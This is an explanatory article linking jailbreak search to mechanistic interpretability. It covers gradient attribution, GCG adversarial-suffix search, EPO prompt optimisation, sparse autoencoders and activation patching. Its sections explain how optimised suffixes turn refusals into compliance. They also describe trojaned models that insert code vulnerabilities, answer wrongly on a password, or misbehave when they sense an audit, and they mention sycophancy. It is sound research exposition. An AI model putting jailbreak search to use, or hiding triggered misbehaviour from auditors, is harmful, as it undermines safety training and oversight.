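# Jailbreak Search and Mechanistic Interpretability: The Methods They Share

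## What are jailbreak search and mechanistic interpretability, and what do they share?

Jailbreak search is the search for inputs that make a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers represent and how they produce its text. The two fields developed with different aims and largely separate literatures, one in computer security and the other among researchers who wanted to explain neural networks, but they rely on much of the same mathematics. A neural network is a function whose output researchers can trace back to its inputs and to every intermediate number, which helps them both find jailbreaks and explain the model.

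*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "mechanistic" for interpretability work that examines a model's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic work by the question researchers ask. Earlier attribution work asked why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic work asks how it solves a whole class of problems. For jailbreaks, explaining why one prompt succeeded is a much smaller task than explaining how refusal works. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, which would require explaining how refusal works.

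### How a transformer produces text, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and each layer adds to it twice: an attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer is

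final vector = embedding + the sum of all attention outputs + the sum of all MLP outputs.

The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Any number the model computes along the way is called an activation. Because the layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of separate components. Barez and colleagues count this among the main reasons transformers suit this kind of analysis.

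After its first round of training, a language model only continues whatever text it is given. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model on ideal human-written responses, train a second model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Among other things, this curbs harmful output by changing the weights so that, after certain requests, the tokens that begin a refusal become far more probable than those that begin an answer, though the model may well still be able to answer.

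A jailbreak is a prompt that shifts those probabilities back. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play, and writing them takes no mathematics. Others contain an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request, which a program usually finds by optimisation. The overlap with interpretability is greatest for optimised jailbreaks, although interpretability tools can also analyse those written by people.

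How much of this work someone can do depends on their access to the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a language model, that includes the weights, and with them every activation and gradient. A black-box attacker can send queries and read replies, but has little or no other knowledge of the system. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is white-box work almost by definition. Developers have that access to their own models, and everyone has it to models whose weights are public. Gradient methods can still work against a model whose weights are secret. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker can build a substitute model, compute an attack on it, and try the result on the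 closed model, where it often still works.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Reading a network's internals neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally. They often model each feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. One proposed reason for the mixing is superposition, in which a model packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the idea of features as directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, which seems right.

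A linear probe tests for a feature that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some property and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers planted a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether an input would trigger it (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing).

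A sparse autoencoder needs no property chosen in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder turns h into a long list z of feature strengths, commonly four to eight times as long as h, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. In its standard form, training minimises

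‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, which drives most features to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most. They have used this method to extract millions of features from large models. Many of these features may have no causal effect on what the model does, so a plausible label is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by experiment.

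### Three shared operations

Most of the common ground comes down to three things one can do with a model whose internals are open.

| Operation | What an attacker asks | What an interpreter asks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise an input | Which prompt makes the model comply? | Which input most strongly activates this neuron or feature? |
| Attribute an output | Which tokens or components does the refusal depend on? | Which tokens or components produced this output, and in what shares? |
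| Edit an activation | Does the refusal disappear if this activation changes? | Does the behaviour change in the way my explanation predicts? |

Unlike ordinary training, optimising an input keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to make a chosen number, inside the network or at its output, as high as possible. When that number is a feature's activation, interpretability researchers call the procedure feature visualization. Attribution traces an output back to the parts that produced it. Editing methods include activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another; ablation, which removes a component or direction; and steering, which adds or scales a direction. One much-studied target for these edits is the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers.

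Jailbreak search and mechanistic interpretability differ most in when the work is done. An attacker can stop once the model complies, even without knowing why it did, while an interpretability researcher who has changed the model's output still has to show that their explanation was right.

### The gradient and the first-order estimate

Behind optimisation and attribution, and behind most decisions about what to edit, is the gradient. Let f be any single number the model produces, say the log-probability of the next token being "Paris", and let x be a vector on which f depends. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes as each entry of x changes. For a change δ in x,

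f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ.

The first-order estimate is the sum of each entry's change multiplied by its rate. It would be exact if f were a straight-line function, and it gets less accurate as f curves more and as δ grows.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient at some position were (0.5, −2). The current token's embedding is (1, 1). Swapping in a token with embedding (2, 0) changes the vector by (1, −1), so the estimated change in f is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. For a token at (1, 2), the estimate is −2. These estimates make the first swap look promising and the second harmful, and they don't require running the model on either. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every position at once, using one forward pass and one backward pass, however many candidates there are.

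### The common origin in image models

In December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a study of image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. They took the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of a photograph and displayed its size as a saliency map, which is bright where a small change to a pixel would move the score most. They justified this method with the first-order estimate. Although the network had not been taught where objects were, they used the maps to locate objects in a public competition with a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for a winner that had trained on locations. They also started from a blank image and adjusted it to raise a class score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values, which produced ghostly composites of the class.

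That same month Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also optimised images, but they started from real photographs and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such changes for every image they tried. In one set of examples, the altered pictures looked unchanged to people, but the network labelled every one an ostrich. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise that made the digits hardly readable, while much smaller optimised changes reduced it to zero. The team named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The other half of their paper is about interpretability. They collected the images that most activated individual units, did the same for random mixtures of units, and found the images for the mixtures just as coherent, an early sign that networks might not represent meaning in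 single neurons.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one step. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error:

change = ε · sign(∇J),

where J is the error that training had minimised. On one network for handwritten digits this produced an error rate of 89.4%. Their explanation was that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, so an image with twice as many pixels allows twice the effect with no single pixel changing any more than before. Many changes too small to notice add up to one that decides the label.

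Liu and colleagues later set out the algebra that connects the two lines of work. When the loss J is the usual cross-entropy, its gradient is the gradient of the correct class's probability multiplied by a negative number. The probability gradient explains the prediction, and reversing its sign gives the direction that lowers that probability fastest. A saliency map shows the size of each entry in the gradient and drops the sign, while the fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign.

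The two fields' methods also shared weaknesses. Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy, a warning that still appears in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Liu and colleagues match the remedies used in each field. Interpretability researchers average the gradient over many slightly altered copies of an image, while some attackers take a random step before computing theirs. Interpretability researchers also add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, while attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. But an attacker can tell at once whether a direction worked by checking whether the label flips. Saliency maps come with no such check, and Barez and colleagues note that some attribution methods have proved insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a serious flaw in an explanation of that model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers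 insist on intervention partly in response to this problem.

### From pixels to tokens and internal components

Tokens can't change by small amounts the way pixels can, because there is nothing between one token and the next. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the gradient only to rank the possible replacements. It represents each character as a vector with a 1 in that character's slot and 0 elsewhere. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is then the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap in the text. Testing every swap exactly would be impractical for a modern language model, because a string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million single swaps.

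HotFlip fooled a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics from their characters more than 90% of the time, even when an attack counted only if the classifier gave the wrong answer with 90% confidence. Changing one letter in "mood" moved one story from world news to science and technology. Word swaps that had to preserve the sentence's meaning were much harder to find, and worked for only 2% of the reviews in a sentiment test. An adversarial suffix doesn't have to preserve any meaning, so that limit doesn't apply to it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, presents HotFlip as a prime example of the link between explaining inputs and attacking them.

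Interpreters apply the same estimate deeper in the network. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a model recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Activation patching compares two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the model on the first, replaces one component's activation a with its value a′ from the second, and records how far the log-probability of "Paris" falls. This measures a causal effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component, and a large model may have billions. Attribution patching estimates the effect as

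∇f(a) · (a′ − a),

which is the token-swap formula with an activation in place of an embedding. *AtP* (2024) puts the cost of scoring every component on a pair of prompts at two forward passes and one backward pass.

This estimate loses some accuracy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that when the gradient is close to zero, the score is small no matter how much the component matters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error to a term the estimate leaves out, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of f. Most of that curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature from these later layers was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections that look only at the component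 miss the problem. The size of the missing term divided by the size of the estimate serves as a warning. The estimate is sound when this ratio is well below 1, but even its sign may be wrong when the ratio is near 1. Computing the term takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, and a version that works in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter model.

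Token swaps raise the same mathematical problem, because going from one embedding to another is a jump, and a straight-line estimate can misjudge the result. Practitioners in both fields have settled on using the gradient to make a shortlist and exact runs to check it. Zhang and Wang estimate a score for every component and correct only the suspicious ones. This can work well because the errors can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in its tests on GPT-2, a small, older language model. HotFlip ranked token swaps by the estimate alone, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later search for adversarial suffixes, runs the model on its shortlisted swaps and keeps the best.

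## How can one search for a prompt that produces a chosen internal state?

A program can search for a prompt that raises a chosen number, such as the activation of one neuron or the log-probability of a reply that an attacker wants. The same program can serve both purposes with little change. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) borrowed an attack algorithm to study neurons. They describe the two tasks as differing mainly in whether the target is at the model's output or inside the model.

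### Why text is harder to search than images

Small repeated steps along the gradient can turn an image into one that excites a chosen neuron, but tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed in small steps. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts.

One tempting shortcut is to let the embeddings drift freely, as if they were pixels, and afterwards replace each one with the nearest real token. A small example shows the trouble with this. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, and the feature's value is

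f(x, y) = x + 2y − y².

The current token has embedding (1, 0), where f is 1. The only other tokens in the vocabulary are C at (1, 3) and D at (1.5, 0.5). A vector that isn't restricted to token embeddings might move to (4, 1), where f is 5, but no token has that embedding. The nearest token is D, where f is 2.25, so replacing the vector with a real token loses most of the gain.

Real models have the same problem in thousands of dimensions. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) attributes it partly to the mismatch between continuous search and discrete tokens, and partly to the fact that model internals often respond to several unrelated things. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which snapping to the nearest token could leave the feature only weakly active.

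The alternative is to stay among real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to score swaps. At (1, 0) the gradient of f is (1, 2), which gives these estimates:

| Swap | Change in embedding | Estimated change in f | True change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| To C | (0, 3) | +6 | −3 |
| To D | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.5 | +1.25 |

Moving to C makes things worse, even though its estimated improvement is four times D's. The −y² term has zero slope at y = 0, so the gradient there doesn't reflect it, but the term subtracts 9 points at C, where y = 3, and only 0.25 at D. Someone who runs the model on both swaps will therefore pick D.

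The same curvature error also distorts attribution patching, and the same warning ratio can be used to detect it. This ratio, the missing term divided by the estimate, is about 0.17 for D but 9/6, or 1.5, for C, which is far too large to trust the estimate.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true ranking. In its tests, the gradient's top choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore useful for shortlisting swaps but unreliable for picking the best one.

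### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

HotFlip, the 2017 method for attacking text classifiers, relied on the estimate and would have chosen C. When Ebrahimi and colleagues needed several changes to the same text, they used beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial solutions at each step instead of one. They recomputed the gradient after each change and added up the estimates. The number of model runs stayed small because it depended on how many changes they made and how many partial solutions they kept, not on the size of the alphabet.

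In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for one short token sequence that would push a model's predictions the same way whatever text it accompanied. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, used it to shortlist replacement tokens, and scored the shortlist by the model's actual error on the batch. They offered the method as an analysis tool as well as an attack. A sequence that works on thousands of texts reflects a general pattern in the model rather than an accident of one text.

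Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, then used a variant of the same search to study what language models learn before fine-tuning, rather than to attack them. The usual test was to write a fill-in-the-blank prompt and see whether the model completed it correctly, but a wrong answer might only mean that the prompt was badly worded. AutoPrompt adds a few tokens to the prompt and searches for the ones that make correct answers most likely. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist k replacements for one token, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best.

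The results suggested that people had been underestimating these models. The model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 85% of the time with a hand-written prompt and 91% of the time with one that AutoPrompt found. On a test of factual recall, the first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method using a single prompt. Because the search learns from labelled examples, some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than from what the model had already learned. The prompts also make little sense to a reader. The best one for RoBERTa put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank.

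Prompt search was applied to jailbreaks last. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find adversarial suffixes, when automatic search had worked poorly against safety-trained models. They acknowledge that its components already existed in very similar forms. The main change from AutoPrompt's search looks minor. AutoPrompt chooses one position in the prompt and tests replacements only there, while GCG shortlists replacements at every position and tests a random sample from all of them. GCG therefore doesn't waste a round on a position where no swap would help.

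With that change, and with the same number of model runs per round, GCG made an open model reproduce a specified string exactly in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Two methods that treat tokens as continuous quantities never succeeded.

Both AutoPrompt and GCG make up for bad estimates by testing many candidates. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models mishandle, criticises this approach for overlooking that first-order estimates are most accurate close to the starting point. In the example above, D is 0.7 units from the current token and C is 3 units away, so a search that preferred nearby tokens would have favoured D before running the model. Such a search would presumably take shorter steps, though, and be more likely to miss a distant token that is better.

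### One round of the search

Take a harmless objective. A researcher suspects that a certain neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, and wants the prompt that activates it most. The search begins with a dozen random tokens, and a round of GCG goes like this:

1. Run the model forwards on the prompt to get the neuron's activation, then backwards to get the gradient. This yields an estimated effect for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
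2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Make a batch of copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy, and keep the one with the highest activation.

The next round starts from the surviving copy. Step 4 takes by far the most computing, which is why the shortlist matters. In the published version, the best copy replaces the old prompt even if it scores lower, so the score can occasionally fall from one round to the next. The four steps are the same whatever f is, so the same search can be used as an attack if f is the log-probability of a particular reply instead of the neuron's activation.

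Without added constraints, this loop usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* that such prompts are less useful for understanding which features a network responds to. This is a serious drawback for anyone who runs the search to interpret the prompts it finds.

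### Adding a preference for likely text

Thompson and colleagues therefore extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which gives up some activation in return for more natural text. For a prompt t it maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t).

Here f(t) is the feature's value and C(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the prompt is under a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it, averaged over the prompt. Twelve-token snippets of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A value of 3.7 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 40, on a geometric average. Thompson and colleagues count anything below about 6 as within the normal range.

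EPO scores a prompt by its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy, so a larger λ favors more likely text. For one neuron, it found a jumble that ends in "example", with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16, and the more readable "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The jumble scores higher when λ is 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), and the readable prompt scores higher when λ is 1 (3.86 to 2.00). They tie when λ is about 0.6.

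No single value of λ suits every feature, because features differ in how strongly they can fire and in how natural their triggers are. EPO therefore keeps a population of prompts, each scored with a different λ. Thompson and colleagues used eight values between 0.1 and 10. In each round, the program uses the gradient shortlist to make 32 altered copies of each prompt and runs the model on all 256. For each λ, it then keeps the copy with the best score, so a copy of a prompt kept for one λ can replace the prompt kept for another. At the end, the researcher can choose from prompts that range from plausible text with a modest activation to nonsense with a high one.

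The jailbreak algorithm GCG is the special case of the interpretability algorithm EPO with one prompt in the population and λ set to zero.

The loop works on outputs as well. Thompson and colleagues used it to find prompts after which the model's next word would be "dog". They had to forbid prompts containing "dog", since otherwise the search often just repeated the word. The best readable prompts were about animals that can quickly startle or rile your dog, and ended at "your" so that the model would supply "dog". Stronger prompts began with "canine" and ended in stray symbols.

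### The "example" neuron

In the most thorough test of EPO, Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times from different random starts, targeting neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters. The strongest prompts were full of phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if", and in one case the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also reacts strongly to typing errors such as "exmaple", which a researcher would have to read a very large amount of text to find.

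Some of the prompts combined several such phrases, as in "ie for example", and activated the neuron more than a single phrase did. Thompson and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron responds to a number of different phrases and adds up their effects. They call these combinations adversarial attacks on the neuron, since hardly anyone would write them. Their interpretation is plausible, but they didn't trace the components that feed the neuron, which would be needed to confirm it.

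A single run can also be unreliable. Across the 60 runs, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. The neuron responds to many unrelated prompts at activations up to about 5, but almost exclusively to example phrases above that. A researcher who had done only one unlucky run would therefore have missed what the neuron mainly does, and might have reported something false.

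A second neuron, in layer 3, was hard to interpret even from the inputs that activated it most strongly. It responded to words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem", to numbered list items, and to the word "depending". Optimisation can find inputs that strongly activate such a neuron, but it can't give the neuron a single meaning, which is one reason later work moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features.

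The same method also gives a kind of attribution, showing which tokens the activation depends on, with little extra computation. After finding a good prompt, Thompson and colleagues used the gradient shortlist again to pick 32 possible replacements for each token and measured how far each one lowered the activation. If even the best replacement caused a large drop, the exact token was essential. By this measure, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens of its prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on words much further back.

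### Optimised prompts or a search through existing text?

Most researchers look for the passages in a large body of text that activate a feature most, instead of optimising a prompt. They can record thousands of features in one pass through the text, so surveying a whole model this way takes much less compute. Optimisation needs a separate run for every feature, and each run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics card in the Pythia experiments. It takes less compute than searching the text when someone cares about only a few features, or about a direction for which nobody has collected examples.

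Existing text may also fail to reveal what a feature responds to. If two properties nearly always occur together in a dataset, such as a topic and the language people discuss it in, the top passages can't show which one activates the feature. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives this as one of its main arguments for constructing inputs for the purpose. In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), the top passages for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. Optimisation also showed that another feature mostly fired on the number "1", contrary to its automatically written description.

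Whether optimised prompts produce stronger activations than existing text depends on how unlikely the prompts are allowed to be. For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared optimised prompts with the 64 strongest passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to ordinary text, the optimised prompts' activations were 1 to 1.5 units higher. They also tested 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found stronger activations than a scan of 100 million tokens. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. This may be an unfair test, because a random direction probably has no meaning of its own, but it is a good reason not to assume that optimisation always finds stronger activations than a scan.

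Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt that activates a feature most can mislead, because it may look nothing like the inputs that activate the feature in everyday use. It seems sensible to read both the optimised prompts and a sample of ordinary passages, including some that activate the feature only moderately, since each can expose mistakes in interpretations based on the other.

### Two benchmarks and an apparent contradiction

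Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to measure how well search methods can edit a text to put a model in a chosen state while keeping the text readable. In 205 of its 715 tasks, the goal is to activate a particular sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, the method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. In the last ten, the method has to recover the trigger for a trojan planted in the model.

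The benchmark counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Prompts below that range often repeat one word, and prompts above it are gibberish. This measure is crude, but on a sample of prompts it closely matched people's fluency ratings, with a correlation of 0.94.

On the feature tasks, EPO produced a higher activation than the top passages from a training corpus for 95.1% of features. It beat GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on 97.3%, even though GPT-4o was given a description of the feature and its top passages. A stronger current model might narrow that gap, but without access to the activations it would still have to guess which text activates the feature most.

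The story tasks show that an optimiser can meet its objective without producing the intended meaning. In one, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it to be "sound". The task was to make "rash", meaning hasty, more likely than "sound". EPO filled the sentence with shingles, fever and headache, which shifted the prediction towards a skin rash. Graham and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can be informative because they reveal which associations the model relies on. However, a researcher who looked only at the score would count this as a success.

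Cardoso and colleagues tested the methods on 486 sparse autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and got what looks like the opposite result for EPO:

| | ContextBench | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 205, from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model | 486, from Gemma 2 2B |
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| EPO beats GCG on | 92.4% of features | 36.8% of features |

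The scoring rules explain most of the disagreement. GCG doesn't optimise for readable text, and most of its prompts fall outside ContextBench's permitted range, so its best results don't count there. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. They also took the best of six prompts that GCG had optimised independently, while EPO optimised a population of prompts, which tends to collapse into small variations of one prompt. EPO is better for finding readable prompts, and GCG with several fresh starts is better for reaching a high activation.

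Cardoso and colleagues tested one argument for a fluency penalty, that it keeps the search away from meaningless tricks. They added penalties of increasing weight to GCG and had three people rate prompts for 60 features, from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for an obvious pattern that matched real examples. Heavier penalties lowered the activations GCG reached, and a moderate penalty didn't significantly improve the ratings. Ratings were better for prompts with higher activations, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG. Prompts that activated a feature more than any passage in the dataset were overwhelmingly easy to interpret, even when they weren't fluent.

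This evidence goes against the view that unreadable prompts teach researchers little about features, at least when the prompts activate those features strongly enough. The evidence is limited because one rater was an author of the paper, the authors wrote the feature explanations shown to raters, and all the features came from a single small model. Sparse autoencoder features are also meant to have one meaning each, so strong activation may be a better guide to them than to a neuron with several meanings. Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts for a reason these ratings don't address. They are looking for inputs that might trigger bad behaviour once a model is in use, where natural text is more likely to appear than gibberish.

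### Why the search still gets stuck

All these methods can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves although much better prompts exist. Many papers call this a "local minimum" because they minimise an error. Suppose a feature responds to "Los Angeles" and the current prompt mentions "San Francisco". Changing one token gives "Los Francisco" or "San Angeles", which are both unlikely text and may not activate the feature. Only changing both tokens together would help, and a search that makes one swap at a time may reject the first swap because it brings no improvement by itself. Thompson and colleagues noticed this problem especially with words that the model splits into two tokens.

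EPO restarts its search every 30 rounds to try to escape local optima. It discards all but one prompt, which it selects using a random weight, and builds a new population from that prompt. Within about ten rounds, the new prompts are typically better than the old ones. Even with restarts, results still varied across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron.

Cardoso and colleagues examined the problem in GCG by running it several times from identical starting prompts on 50 features, most of them hard. Random choices during the search made the final activations differ, with a median spread of 20% of the strongest activation in the dataset. In 62% of comparisons, starting from a prompt written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

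The gradient shortlist is part of the problem. Swaps that raised the activation were hardly more common near the top of the list than near the bottom. The largest increases did cluster near the top, so the shortlist was still worth using. But many good swaps had poor estimates, especially those involving punctuation and formatting tokens.

The paper's own method, ADAPT, is designed to address each of these weaknesses. It first uses a beam search without gradients to build several promising prompts from tokens the model predicts are likely, rather than starting from a random prompt. It then alternates between swaps from the gradient shortlist and swaps from the model's predictions, keeping separate groups of prompts so that one early success can't displace the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a gradient-free beam search,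 on 84.0%. GCG had done better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why combining the two approaches worked well throughout the model.

Graham and colleagues tried changing more of the prompt at once. One of their variants of EPO gives the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for new versions. Another freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and has a second model rewrite everything in between. These variants beat standard EPO on 57% and 60% of features respectively, a modest improvement. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents now devise better search algorithms.

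Better algorithms may not be enough when partial progress toward the right prompt doesn't improve the objective. One group of ContextBench tasks uses models trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appears in the prompt. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, but neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. A search that swaps one token at a time gets no signal from finding half a password, because the model's answers don't change until the whole password is present.

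Changing the optimisation target can make the search much more effective. Another of the models gave wrong answers when the text suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO optimised for wrong answers, it never found prompts that resembled this trigger. The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognise the trigger in the model's activations, and used EPO to find prompts that pushed the activations in the probe's direction. These prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a developer searching for an unknown trojan wouldn't have.

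## What happens inside a model when an optimised suffix works?

GCG can find a string of about 20 tokens that turns a refusal into an answer. The string is usually gibberish, so the explanation for the change has to come from the model's activations. Comparing the activations on a refused prompt with those on a successful attack isn't enough, because many will differ and most of the differences may be side effects.

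*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. When the model became sycophantic, one of its attention heads shifted its attention more than any other. It took an intervention to show that this head had no causal effect on the behaviour and that its shift was a consequence of a state the model had already reached.

### Attention knockout

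Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head scores each token up to and including the current one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then gathers information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout. To test whether the last position in "The Eiffel Tower is in" takes important information from "Eiffel Tower", a researcher blocks attention from that position to those tokens and checks whether the model still predicts "Paris". Blocking attention at different layers in turn shows where in the model the information arrives. In the 2023 experiments, the last position took in information about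 the relation (here, being located somewhere) first and about the subject later.

If the prediction collapses, it depended on that route for that prompt. The knockout doesn't show what information travelled along the route, or whether the route alone would have been enough. If the prediction survives, the information may still have arrived through tokens in between.

Blocking attention to some tokens also strengthens the influence of the others, because the usual method sets the blocked scores to minus infinity before the softmax, and the remaining weights must still add up to one. If a head had given 80% of its weight to the blocked tokens, the weight on every other token rises fivefold.

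### Activation patching, in two directions

What activation patching can prove depends on which run the activation is copied from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying from a run without the behaviour into a run with it tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, tests sufficiency by copying activations from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum and looking for a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".

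Disrupting components and restoring them can give different results. Suppose component C produces a behaviour only when A and B are both active. Disrupting either one removes the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so a researcher who only tests by restoring one component at a time will miss both. If C needs only one of the two, disrupting A alone has no effect because B is still active, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

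Real transformers contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads that take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

Calling a component "sufficient" can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron responds to the combination. The head is just as essential as the neuron, but restoring the neuron alone restores the answer because its restored value already includes the head's contribution. Patches later in the network include the results of more earlier computation.

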